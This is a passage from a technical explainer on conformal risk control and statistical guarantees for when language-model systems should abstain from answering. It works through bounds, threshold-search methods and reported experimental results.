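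$$p\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^N\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the chance that a given bad setting passes the calibration test.

With 19 calibration examples, a target of 10% and $p$ of 30%, a setting passes if at most one example has a loss of 1, which happens about 1% of the time. With 10 bad settings, the expected loss is 3%, well within the target. With 100 it is 19%, and with 1,000 it is 30%, as high as if the company had chosen a setting without looking at the calibration examples. With $p$ close to 1 and enough settings, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

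A monotone loss prevents this because chance cannot lower the measured error at each threshold independently. If the system sends a wrong answer at one threshold, it also sends that answer at every lower threshold.

The simplest repair is to make the loss monotone by force. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each loss by its worst value over all thresholds that are at least as cautious,

$$\tilde L_i(\lambda) = \sup_{\lambda' \ge \lambda} L_i(\lambda'),$$

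and run the same method on the result. The guarantee then holds in full, but the method is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

Replacing each loss with its worst value at the current or any stricter threshold does not help with the selective error rate. In the rewritten version of that rate, right answers have negative losses, which offset the positive losses of wrong ones. But a strict enough threshold withholds any right answer and makes its loss zero, so its worst value is zero and it no longer offsets anything. The imaginary worst-case question alone then pushes the total above its limit of zero, and the system abstains on every question. Angelopoulos and colleagues also propose taking the worst value of the average loss instead of the worst value of each loss. This is much less conservative, but they prove the bound only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration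 set.

Two results from 2026 keep the original loss and add an error term instead. Angelopoulos splits the old proof into two steps, showing that monotonicity makes the choice of threshold stable and that stability bounds the risk. A rule is stable if the average loss on a question rises only slightly when the threshold is set without that question. The largest such rise is β. If the rule would keep the risk at or below α − β when given all $n+1$ examples, it keeps the risk at or below α when given only $n$. For a monotone loss, β is zero, which recovers the original theorem.

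For other losses, β depends on the problem. For selective error, for example, it depends on how far one deletion moves the cut-off. If the loss varies smoothly with the threshold, and the average loss crosses the target steeply and only once, β shrinks in proportion to $1/(n+1)$. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data. For an ImageNet classifier that abstains when unsure, the estimate with 1,000 calibration images was 0.006. The classifier's accuracy on the images it answered was slightly below the required 90% without adjustment, and slightly above it after β was subtracted from the target loss. The adjusted results are not fully guaranteed, because nobody has proved that the resampling estimate of β is large enough.

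*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* gives an error term that needs no such estimate. If the company fixes a list of $m$ candidate thresholds in advance and the examples are independent, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}.$$

The most cautious candidate must have a risk of at most α, but its loss on individual examples may be higher. For 100 candidates and a maximum loss of 1, the term is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration examples, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.006 with 100,000. To get a strict guarantee, the company subtracts the term from its target and runs the rule with that lower target.

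With 199 questions, this term is about 0.126, more than twice the insurer's whole 5% target. The insurer would need more than 1,250 questions for the lowered target to be positive. The correction for a monotone loss is only 0.005 with 199 questions. The formula allows for the worst possible loss, and at 1,000 examples the term is nearly ten times the instability that Angelopoulos estimated on ImageNet. But some losses are almost that bad. The same paper constructs cases in which the excess is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$, so a much smaller term would require some knowledge of the loss.

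### Using up the unspent budget

Even for monotone losses, the original rule can be more cautious than necessary because it treats the unseen example as if it had the largest possible loss at every threshold. At a cautious threshold, the loss may never come near that maximum. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to measure this slack and use it to choose a less cautious threshold.

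The new rule is based on an exact test of validity. For any collection of $n+1$ examples, the test holds out each one in turn, sets the threshold on the others and records the loss on the held-out example. A rule that ignores the order of the calibration examples is valid for all exchangeable data if and only if these losses sum to at most $(n+1)\alpha$ for every collection. When the sum is smaller, the new rule divides the difference equally among the $n+1$ examples, then lowers the threshold as far as it can without raising the loss on any possible new example by more than that example's share.

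In a small case from the paper, examples are of two types, high and low. At a setting λ between 0 and 1, a high example has a loss of $1-\lambda$ and a low one has half of that. There are two calibration examples and the target is 1/2. If both are low, the original rule sets λ to 1/2. A refinement that uses the largest possible loss at each setting, instead of a fixed maximum, lowers it to 1/4. If the third example is high, the three held-out losses are 3/4, 3/10 and 3/10. They add up to 27/20, while the total allowed is 3/2. Dividing the remaining 3/20 equally allows each example another 1/20 of loss, so λ can fall to 1/5. Further rounds lower it towards 1/8.

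For any calibration set, the resulting threshold is never more cautious than the original, and the guarantee stays the same. Bai and Ramdas tried repeated rounds on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%. The average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average number of labels returned fell by 17.2%, from 10.77 to 8.92.

The insurer gains nothing from this equal division, because each share is at most α (0.05) and lowering the threshold at all would raise the loss on some possible wrong draft from 0 to 1. The division helps when losses are graded and can rise by small amounts. The method takes more computation, because each round has to consider every possible new example and rerun the earlier rule on the altered calibration sets.

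### Two tests on language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of conformal risk control for abstention. The researchers had Google's Gemini Pro write one answer to each question without randomness and ten more with randomness. They then prompted the same model to judge how many of the ten agreed with the first, and used that number as the confidence score. The method bounded the overall error rate.

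They tested this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test on which many of the model's answers were long. They kept 20% of each dataset for testing and drew ten calibration sets of each of several sizes from the rest. The method kept the error rate within its bound on both datasets. On Temporal Sequences, it abstained much less than a system that used the probability of the answer's wording as its score, while on TriviaQA the two scores did about equally well. This fits with the wording's probability being a weaker sign of correctness for longer answers. Without the correction for the unseen question, the error rate could exceed the target when the calibration set was small.

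Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also applied the method to their automatic grader, checking 100 answers by hand for each dataset. On TriviaQA, grading answers by how many of the reference's words they contained produced no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, the same test produced 13 mistakes and a common measure of word overlap produced 45. They therefore prompted the model to rate each answer's similarity to the reference from 1 to 10 and accepted ratings of 7 or more, which produced 4 mistakes. A stricter cut-off cannot increase the number of wrong answers that the grader accepts, so this loss is monotone and the theorem applies. Adding the imaginary case gives about 1/101 for TriviaQA and 5/101 for Temporal Sequences. On average, the measured error rates therefore understate the true ones by at most about 1 and 5 percentage points, respectively. The allowance is small on TriviaQA, but it would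 double a measured error rate of 5% on Temporal Sequences.

Gu and colleagues ran a larger study. Their models solved each problem 16 times, and the confidence score was the winning answer's share of the vote, with higher-rated solutions given more weight. The researchers set each threshold on 200 problems, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The table gives results for GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, MATH and its hardest part, MATH-Hard. In these runs, a reward model (a separate model trained to judge answers) rated the solutions.

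| Problems and model | Base error rate | Overall error rate, target 10% | Answer rate | Overall error rate, target 5% | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 46.6% | 9.4% | 55% | 4.6% | 45% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 28.0% | 9.8% | 75% | 4.9% | 63% |
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12.6% | 9.4% | 95% | 4.2% | 80% |
| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 13.2% | 10.7% | 96% | 5.0% | 77% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 8.9% | 96% | 4.8% | 86% |

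The theorem concerns the average over all possible divisions, so a mean of 10.7% over 20 divisions does not contradict it. In a similar run, the error rate varied between divisions with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so an average of 20 could easily be off by half a point. Across 28 comparisons at the two targets, the mean error rate exceeded the target in 4, by at most 0.7 points. When Gu and colleagues left out the correction for the unseen problem, the mean exceeded the target in 18.

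In that similar run, with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K and a 10% target, the number of calibration problems also varied. The mean error rate stayed between 9.4% and 10.2% for every size from 50 to 500. The standard deviation between divisions fell from 4.0 points with 50 problems to 1.1 with 500, so a larger calibration set made any single threshold much more dependable.

The lower bound can fail when scores are bunched, as they are in a plain majority vote among 16 solutions. The winning answer's share of the vote can take at most 16 values, so many problems tie, and the threshold must let through all the errors in a tied group or none of them. On MATH-Hard with a 10% target, the plain vote had an error rate of 7.9%, below the 9.0% that the lower bound would require if scores varied continuously. It answered 50% of the problems, while the weighted vote answered 55%.

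At a stricter target of 2%, the system answered no MATH problems in most divisions of the data when used with the largest model, Qwen3-14B. On 35 of the 1,300 problems, the model gave the same answer all 16 times and the grader marked it wrong. Such answers receive the maximum confidence score, so the only way to remove these errors is to abstain on everything. A calibration set of 200 problems contains about five of them, but the 2% target allows only three errors. At least 24 of the 35 answers were in fact correct, but the grader rejected them for their form, such as −1/4 where the reference was −0.25.

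## Bounding the error of the threshold actually deployed

Conformal risk control bounds the insurer's error rate only on average over possible calibration sets. A stronger promise covers the one threshold that the company will actually use. The company chooses a *failure probability*, written δ, and requires that

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $R(\hat\lambda)$ is the true risk of the chosen threshold and the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. Suppose δ is 10% and 100 insurers each collect their own calibration questions. On average, at least 90 of them will get a threshold with a true error rate of at most 5%. The promise does not limit how bad the other thresholds can be, and no insurer can tell which group it is in.

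The rule from the previous section falls well short of this. Angelopoulos and Bates show that in conformal prediction, a threshold calibrated on 1,000 examples with a 10% target typically has a true error rate between 8% and 12%. Under the conditions that make the insurer's expected error rate exactly 5%, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in ten then gives a threshold with an error rate above 7%.

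The methods below assume that the calibration questions are independent draws from one population.

### Testing one threshold

Suppose the company had fixed the threshold at 0.80 before looking at any labels. To test it, the company supposes that the true overall error rate is 5% and calculates how often 199 questions would then produce as few errors as it saw. If it saw $k$ errors in $n$ questions, this probability is

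$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

Statisticians call $p$ a p-value. If $p$ is at most δ, the company certifies the threshold, meaning it accepts that the threshold's risk is at most α. A threshold whose true risk is above α passes this test with probability at most δ.

A threshold of 0.80 gives 9 errors and a p-value of 0.46, so it fails the test by a wide margin. With 6 errors the p-value is 0.127, and with 5 it is 0.064. The test therefore allows at most 5 wrong answers among the 199 questions, compared with 9 under the guarantee that holds on average. Of the four thresholds in the earlier table, only 0.90 passes, with 4 errors.

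The selective error rate counts only answered questions. With 80 answers, one error gives a p-value of 0.086 and two give 0.231, so a threshold passes with at most one error, and the insurer has 9 errors. The table shows how many answers a threshold needs to pass at a 5% target and a failure probability of 10%.

| Wrong answers | Fewest answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
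| 3 | 132 |
| 4 | 158 |

The threshold of 0.90 fails this test, because it lets through 4 errors and fewer than 80 answers.

The same calculation can produce an upper bound on the error rate instead of a verdict. This bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate at which the p-value would be exactly 10%. For 9 errors in 80 answers it is 17.2%, so the company could promise its customers a selective error rate no higher than that at this threshold, but could not promise the 11.25% it observed.

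In practice, nobody knows a good threshold in advance. The methods differ mainly in how they search for one.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, bounds the selective error rate with a binary search. It sorts the calibration examples by confidence score, starts with the threshold that accepts the top half, and computes the binomial upper bound on the error rate among those answers. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a lower threshold; otherwise, it moves to a higher one. Each move goes halfway through the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps with $m$ examples. To account for the repeated tests, the algorithm divides the failure probability equally among the steps. The insurer's 199 questions need 8 steps, each with a failure probability of 1.25%.

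They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with about 5,000 calibration images and a failure probability of 0.1%. The classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96% and got 4.86% of those wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

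The proof uses a binomial bound that assumes a threshold fixed in advance, but the search picks each threshold after seeing results on the same questions. Depending on those results, it could test any of many more than eight thresholds. For a fixed list of thresholds, the guarantee still holds if the true selective error rate never rises as the threshold gets stricter. In that case, if a safe threshold fails its test by bad luck, the search moves only to stricter thresholds, which are also safe. The search can therefore first certify an unsafe threshold only while following the path it would take if every verdict were correct, and that path has at most eight tests. However, the selective error rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter, as the example with five draft replies showed.

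The search can also go wrong with a small calibration set. Suppose the insurer's system makes one error in the top 100 answers. The p-value is 0.037, which is above 0.0125, so the search tries the top 50. That threshold fails even if all 50 answers are correct, because passing at this level takes at least 86 answers without an error. Stricter thresholds leave even fewer answers, so they fail too, and the search ends at a threshold that only one calibration question clears. The algorithm returns this threshold with an error bound of almost 99%. A user who does not check the bound will deploy a threshold with no useful guarantee.

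This may explain an odd result in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, where Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the search on language models. One model was wrong on only 6% of MATH-L5, a set of hard mathematics problems. With a 5% error target, the search accepted about 1% of the model's answers, and on average 11% of those were wrong.

Their main experiments used 1,000 calibration examples and show how many answers are lost by using the search. They compared the search with their own method, which bounds the expected share of wrong answers in a batch. Both had a target of 10%, and the search had a failure probability of 20%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MedMCQA consists of medical exam questions.

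| Test and model | Base error rate | Search: wrong among answers | Search: answer rate | Batch average: wrong among answers | Batch average: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 7.7% | 73% | 10.0% | 80% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 6.6% | 31% | 9.9% | 41% |
| MedMCQA, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 4.6% | 16% | 9.9% | 38% |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 3.7% | 9% | 9.9% | 21% |

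The gap was largest where few answers were safe to give. The binomial margin around a threshold's error rate widens as the threshold lets fewer answers through.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended the stronger guarantee to any monotone loss. The paper deals with systems that return a set of possible answers. For example, a system that reads brain scans might return several diagnoses, with a loss of 100 if the set leaves out a stroke the patient has had and 0.1 if it leaves out "normal" for a healthy patient.

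At each threshold, the method computes an upper bound on the risk that holds with probability $1-\delta$ at that threshold. It then chooses the least cautious threshold such that the bound is below α there and at every more cautious threshold.

The method tests many thresholds but needs no correction for multiple testing. Let λ₀ be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α. Because the risk is monotone, every threshold with a risk above α is less cautious than λ₀. The method can choose such a threshold only if the upper bound at λ₀ was below α, the true risk there. That happens with probability at most δ. The company does not need to know λ₀ for this to hold, as long as λ₀ exists.

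To bound the overall error rate, the insurer would lower its threshold until just before a sixth wrong answer would pass. If wrong drafts are plentiful and their scores are never tied, the true error rate at this threshold averages 3% and exceeds 5% for 6.4% of calibration sets, compared with 46% under conformal risk control. The average is two percentage points below the 5% the insurer allows, so the insurer withholds more answers in exchange for the extra assurance.

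A larger calibration set reduces this effect. Bates and colleagues consider a set large enough when the upper bound is within about 10% of the true risk. In their simulations, this took about 1,000 examples for a target of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. The failure probability matters much less. Under the simplest bound, cutting it from 10% to 1% widens the margin by a factor of only 1.4.

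### Why trying many thresholds gives false certificates

If the risk is not monotone, each threshold with a risk above α adds another chance of a false certificate, just as a long row of bad settings can make conformal risk control fail. With ten such thresholds and independent tests at the 10% level, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Thresholds tested on the same questions share most of their answers, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

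The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability by the number of thresholds. With 100 candidates, the insurer would test each at 0.1%. A threshold would then pass with at most 1 wrong answer among 199 questions, compared with 5 for a single test.

Another option is to choose the threshold on separate data and test it once. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for each approach in a system that checks mathematical answers with the proof language Lean. Splitting the data avoids the correction but leaves fewer labelled questions for the test. If the insurer chose its threshold on 100 questions and tested it on the other 99, it could make at most 1 error in the test and still pass.

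### Learn then test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022; published in a statistics journal in 2025) treats the task as multiple hypothesis testing. The user lists candidate settings and computes a p-value for each, under the hypothesis that its risk is above α. A multiple-testing procedure then certifies some of the settings, with a probability of at most δ that any of them is certified falsely. Because this guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, the user may pick any of them, and may use the same data to find the one with the highest answer rate.

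The Bonferroni correction is one such procedure. For thresholds, the authors recommend *fixed-sequence testing*, which goes as follows.

1. Before looking at the labels, put the thresholds in order, starting with the most cautious.
2. Test the first threshold at the full level δ.
3. If it passes, certify it and test the next one, again at the full level.
4. Stop at the first failure.

The procedure needs no correction for the number of tests. It can certify a threshold whose true risk is above α only if it reaches the first such threshold in the order and that threshold passes its test, because later thresholds are tested only after a pass. The chance of passing that one test is at most δ. Any further false certificates can occur only after this first one, so they don't increase the probability of making at least one.

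This proof requires only that the order in which thresholds are tested be chosen in advance. The risk does not have to fall as the threshold gets stricter, so the method can bound the selective error rate. A poor order reduces the number of questions the model answers, because one unlucky failure ends the search even if later thresholds would have passed. To reduce that danger, the user can start at several places in the order and divide δ equally among them. With 20 starting places, each test has a level of δ/20, however many thresholds there are.

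When the goal is to bound the selective error rate, the most cautious threshold is often a bad place to start a scan, because it lets through so few answers that even a perfect record is weak evidence of a low error rate. At a 5% target, the insurer needs at least 45 answers to pass any test, so a scan that starts at a threshold with 25 answers stops immediately. In their ImageNet test, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. That was enough because their target was 15%, which 15 answers with no errors can meet.

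The insurer can use old, unlabelled customer questions to choose the threshold where the scan starts. The system can draft and score replies to these questions, which shows how many answers each threshold lets through. If about 40% of the questions clear a threshold of 0.80, the scan could start there, with about 80 answers in the calibration set expected to clear it. Choosing the start on separate questions also keeps the order of the scan fixed in advance.

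The framework can handle several requirements at once. For each setting, the user computes one p-value per requirement and keeps the largest, so a setting passes only if it meets all of them. The insurer could require a selective error rate of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 30%, and the method would certify no threshold if none convincingly met both.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the open-source library MAPIE, uses this to set two thresholds for a judge that flags made-up answers. The judge calls an answer sound if its score is below the lower threshold, made-up if it is above the upper one, and abstains in between. The user wants at least 80% of the "made-up" verdicts and 85% of the "sound" verdicts to be right, with abstention on at most 20% of answers. The judge's scores are simulated. In this run, the thresholds chosen by their plain calibration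 results and the certified thresholds both met the requirements on the test data. With the plain choice, the judge never abstained and 81.5% of its "made-up" verdicts were right, which exceeds the requirement by a margin small enough to be luck. With the certified thresholds, it abstained on 7.7% of test answers and 88% of its "made-up" verdicts were right.

### Bounds for graded losses

The exact binomial test works only when each answer is scored as either right or wrong. If the loss can be a fraction, such as the share of false claims in a summary, the user needs a bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1.

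Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest one. The chance that the mean loss on $n$ examples falls short of the true risk by $x$ or more is at most $e^{-2nx^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for $x$ gives the upper bound

$$\hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the insurer, the added margin is 0.076. This is more than the 5% target, so the insurer cannot certify a 5% error rate with 199 questions, even if the system makes no errors. Certifying 5% would take 461 questions without an error. The margin is so wide because it allows for the most variable loss, which is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A loss that is 1 only about 5% of the time varies much less.

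The *empirical Bernstein* bound uses the variation actually observed. With $\hat\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the calibration losses, it is

$$\hat R(\lambda) + \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Suppose the company grades 1,000 summaries, with an average loss of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The Bernstein bound is 3.8%, while Hoeffding's is 6.4%. The last term of the Bernstein bound accounts for estimating the variation from the same data. It shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, but with 199 questions it is 0.035, most of the insurer's 5% target.

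The *Hoeffding–Bentkus* bound takes the better of two results. One is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, which takes account of how close the risk is to 0 or 1. The other is Bentkus's inequality, by which the chance of a low mean loss is at most $e$ (about 2.72) times the corresponding binomial probability. As a p-value, the bound is

$$p = \min\Bigl(e^{-n\,h(\hat R,\alpha)},\; e\cdot P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R\rceil\bigr)\Bigr),$$

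where $h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ and the mean loss $\hat R$ is at most α. It is close to the exact test for right-or-wrong losses, but it does not adapt to graded losses that vary little.

*Betting* bounds do adapt. They use an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 pound and bets, one answer at a time, that the system's losses are below the target α. With a stake of $\kappa$, each answer multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \kappa(\alpha - \text{loss})$. If the true risk is α or more, these bets do not make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ pounds is at most δ. Reaching 10 pounds is therefore enough evidence to certify a threshold at a failure probability of 10%. The gambler may adjust the stake to the losses seen so far, but must set it before seeing the next loss.

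With a 5% target and a constant stake of one half, each right answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.025 and each wrong one by 0.525. After 199 questions with 3 errors, the gambler has about 18 pounds, and the threshold passes. With 4 errors, the gambler has 9.4 pounds, and the threshold fails.

The table compares these rules for the insurer's overall error rate, with a 5% target and a failure probability of 10%.

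| Rule | Most errors allowed in 199 questions |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control (average promise) | 9 |
| Exact binomial | 5 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 4 |
| Betting, constant stake of one half | 3 |
| Exact binomial, corrected for 100 thresholds | 1 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 |
| Hoeffding | Fails even with no errors |

Bates and colleagues recommend the exact test when the loss is always 0 or 1. For graded losses they recommend a betting bound, which was the tightest in all their simulations with such losses. They also tried the usual normal approximation, which has no finite-sample guarantee. Its upper bound fell below the true risk too often when the risk was small and the calibration set was not large.

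### Kotte's comparison on language models

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared three of these bounds on four kinds of task: picking out names in text, filling in structured records, answering questions and classifying. The study tested 716 combinations, drawn from six open-weight models, eight datasets, up to six confidence scores and four targets between 5% and 20%. Although the title refers to conformal risk control, the guarantee is the stronger one, with a failure probability of 10%. It applies to the average loss among the answers given. Kotte searched for thresholds by fixed-sequence testing.

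| Targets | Combinations | Certified by Hoeffding | Certified by empirical Bernstein | Certified by betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| 30% | 179 | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| 40% | 179 | 57 | 48 | 55 |

At the strict targets, Bernstein's bound certified every combination that Hoeffding's did, and the betting bound certified every combination that Bernstein's did. In the main split, no certified threshold had an error rate above its target on the test data. Over five random splits, each bound had one violation, out of 261 certificates for Hoeffding's, 361 for Bernstein's and 409 for betting. The guarantee allows far more violations, so all three bounds were conservative. Most combinations failed certification because the model's base error rate was well above the target, which forces any method to abstain often.

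The better bounds also led to fewer abstentions. Among the 51 combinations that all three certified, the average abstention rate was 7.6% with Hoeffding's bound, 6.9% with Bernstein's and 6.2% with betting. Betting had its largest relative advantage when labels were scarce. With calibration sets cut to 10% of the data, betting certified 4.2% of combinations, compared with 1.9% for Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding.

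At looser targets, Hoeffding's bound did better than Bernstein's. Kotte attributes this to the last term in Bernstein's formula, which is large when a threshold lets through few answers. The term matters more in this search because each scan began at the strictest threshold with at least 20 answers, and a failure there ended the scan. With exactly 20 answers, Bernstein's last term alone is 0.37, while Hoeffding's whole margin is 0.27. At a 30% target, a threshold that let through 20 answers with no errors would therefore pass with Hoeffding's bound but fail with Bernstein's.

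The starting point also affects the strict targets. At a 20% target, a threshold with no errors needs 26 answers to pass with betting, 36 with Bernstein's bound and 38 with Hoeffding's, so a scan that began with exactly 20 answers could not certify anything. Certificates were possible only where so many answers shared the highest scores that the first threshold let through dozens. A later start might have certified more combinations with every bound and changed the gaps between their results. Kotte also used $\ln(2/\delta)$ in all the formulas, although Hoeffding's bound requires only $\ln(1/\delta)$, which made its margin 14% wider than necessary.

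Kotte ran the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound as a check. It produced 479 certificates, more than any of the other three bounds. The error rate on the test data exceeded the target for 6 of them, or 1.3%, far below the 10% that the guarantee allows. Kotte kept the other bounds as the main results because their certificates almost never failed on the test data, but a user who has already accepted a 10% failure probability gains little from that extra caution and has more answers withheld.

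## How much abstention a guarantee requires

When a model's base error rate μ is above the target level α, a system can reduce its selective error rate to the target only by withholding answers. Kotte gives a formula for the minimum it must withhold. The formula applies to every confidence score and every way of choosing the threshold, so a developer can use it before calibration.

### The minimum for any rule

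Let $p$ be the answer rate. Each of the model's errors is either in an answer that the system gives or in one that it withholds. If the selective error rate is at most α, the answers given account for at most $\alpha p$ of the base error rate. The withheld answers account for at most $1-p$, because no loss exceeds 1. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

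With a base error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, the system must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of questions. Out of 1,000 drafts, 240 are wrong. If the system withholds 156 drafts, all of them wrong, it sends 844 replies with 84 errors, just under 10%. Withholding a right answer raises the error rate, because it reduces the number of replies but not the number of errors, so even a system that could identify every wrong draft would have to withhold 156.

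The minimum abstention rate is slightly lower when the guarantee bounds the overall error rate. The system may then send wrong answers to a fraction $\alpha$ of all questions, instead of $\alpha p$, so it must withhold at least $\mu - \alpha$, or 14%, of its drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, it can withhold 140 wrong ones and send the other 100 wrong ones among 860 replies. This minimum is $1-\alpha$ times the one for the selective error rate, so the two are close when $\alpha$ is small.

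But they are close only for a perfect score. If the scores are pure noise, the system can meet the overall target by answering a random 42% of questions, but it can meet the selective target only by abstaining on all of them.

Graded losses can push the minimum abstention rate above the floor. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that μ is 50%, and the target is 25%. The formula gives a floor of one third, but even a perfect ranking has to withhold half the outputs, because few of those it withholds are completely wrong. If losses cannot exceed some maximum $M < 1$, the floor rises to $(\mu-\alpha)/(M-\alpha)$. Kotte looked for such a maximum in eight datasets and found one only where the base error rate was already below the target.

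### From the floor to real abstention rates

A real score withholds right answers along with wrong ones. Let $w$ be the share of withheld answers that are wrong. For a system exactly at its target, the same accounting gives

$$1-p = \frac{\mu-\alpha}{w-\alpha}.$$

In the example with a 24% base error rate, the system abstains on 15.6% of questions if every withheld answer is wrong, 35% if half of them are, and 70% if only 30% are. If only 24% of withheld answers are wrong, the same as the base rate, the score is no better than chance and the system abstains on every question.

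The language-model tests by Huang and colleagues, described in the previous section, can be set against the floor for their 10% target.

| Test and model | Base error rate | Floor | Abstention, batch average | Abstention, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 9.1% | 20% | 27% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 28.8% | 59% | 69% |
| MedMCQA, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 26.0% | 62% | 84% |
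| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 33.8% | 79% | 91% |

The batch-average method's error rate was close to the target, so it abstained more than the floor because the score doesn't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. In all four rows, about half of the answers it withheld were right. The search's extra abstention comes from its safety margin, which would shrink with more labelled examples.

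Some scores bring the abstention rate closer to the floor. When Gu and colleagues used a weighted vote on MATH-Hard with a 10% target for the overall error rate, the floor was 36.6% and the system abstained on 45% of problems. About 83% of the withheld answers were wrong.

### How well six scores rank answers

Kotte measured how well each score separates right outputs from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures below are averages over five models, and the floors are for a 10% target.

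| Dataset | Base error rate | Floor | Token margin | Likelihood | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL (names in news) | 35.6% | 28.4% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Few-NERD (names in Wikipedia) | 54.0% | 48.9% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| WNUT (names in social media) | 48.0% | 42.2% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
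| NQ Open (search-engine questions) | 80.4% | 78.2% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, science | 51.6% | 46.2% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MMLU, humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| JSON-Extract (filling in records) | 3.3% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Token margin is the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, and likelihood is based on the probability of the whole output. Neither needs extra samples, and both were close to chance on names and multiple-choice questions. Self-consistency, the share of ten samples that match the model's main output, was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. Semantic entropy measures how widely the ten samples spread over different answers. It did poorly, which Kotte attributes to grouping samples only when their text matched exactly. The last two scores each suit one kind of task. Agreement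 among samples on individual names reached 0.62 to 0.69, and agreement on the fields of a record reached 0.73.

On NQ Open, the models' average confidence was 81%, but 80% of their answers were wrong. Self-consistency still ranked the answers well, but no score led to a certificate at any target up to 20%. Kotte attributes this to the high base error rate and argues that the difficulty of certification depends on the ratio of μ to α rather than on the bound or the score.

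An abstention floor of 78% still allows a guarantee for a system that answers about one question in five. The calibration set had some 2,170 questions, of which the models got about 420 right on average. A threshold that let through only those correct answers would pass a 10% target under every bound in the study. The study also reports 35 certificates in cases where the base error rate exceeded the target, all with abstention at or above the floor. On NQ Open, the scores put too many errors at the very top of the ranking. A discrimination of 0.81 describes the whole ranking, so a score can reach it and still have a group of confident mistakes at the top, like the MATH problems that one model got wrong 16 times out of 16. The search added to the problem by starting from thresholds with as few as 20 answers.

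Combining scores never earned a certificate where no single score had one. Kotte fitted a weighted combination on examples kept apart from those used to set the threshold. The combination improved discrimination in 23 of 34 cases, but by only 0.004 on average. With the betting bound, it earned 2 certificates, while the best single score earned 13. This comparison favors the single scores, because the combination was compared with the best of up to six. Both the combination and the single scores also had only half the usual calibration data.

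A better model helps more, because it lowers the floor itself. The table shows this for the Qwen2.5 family, again with a 10% target.

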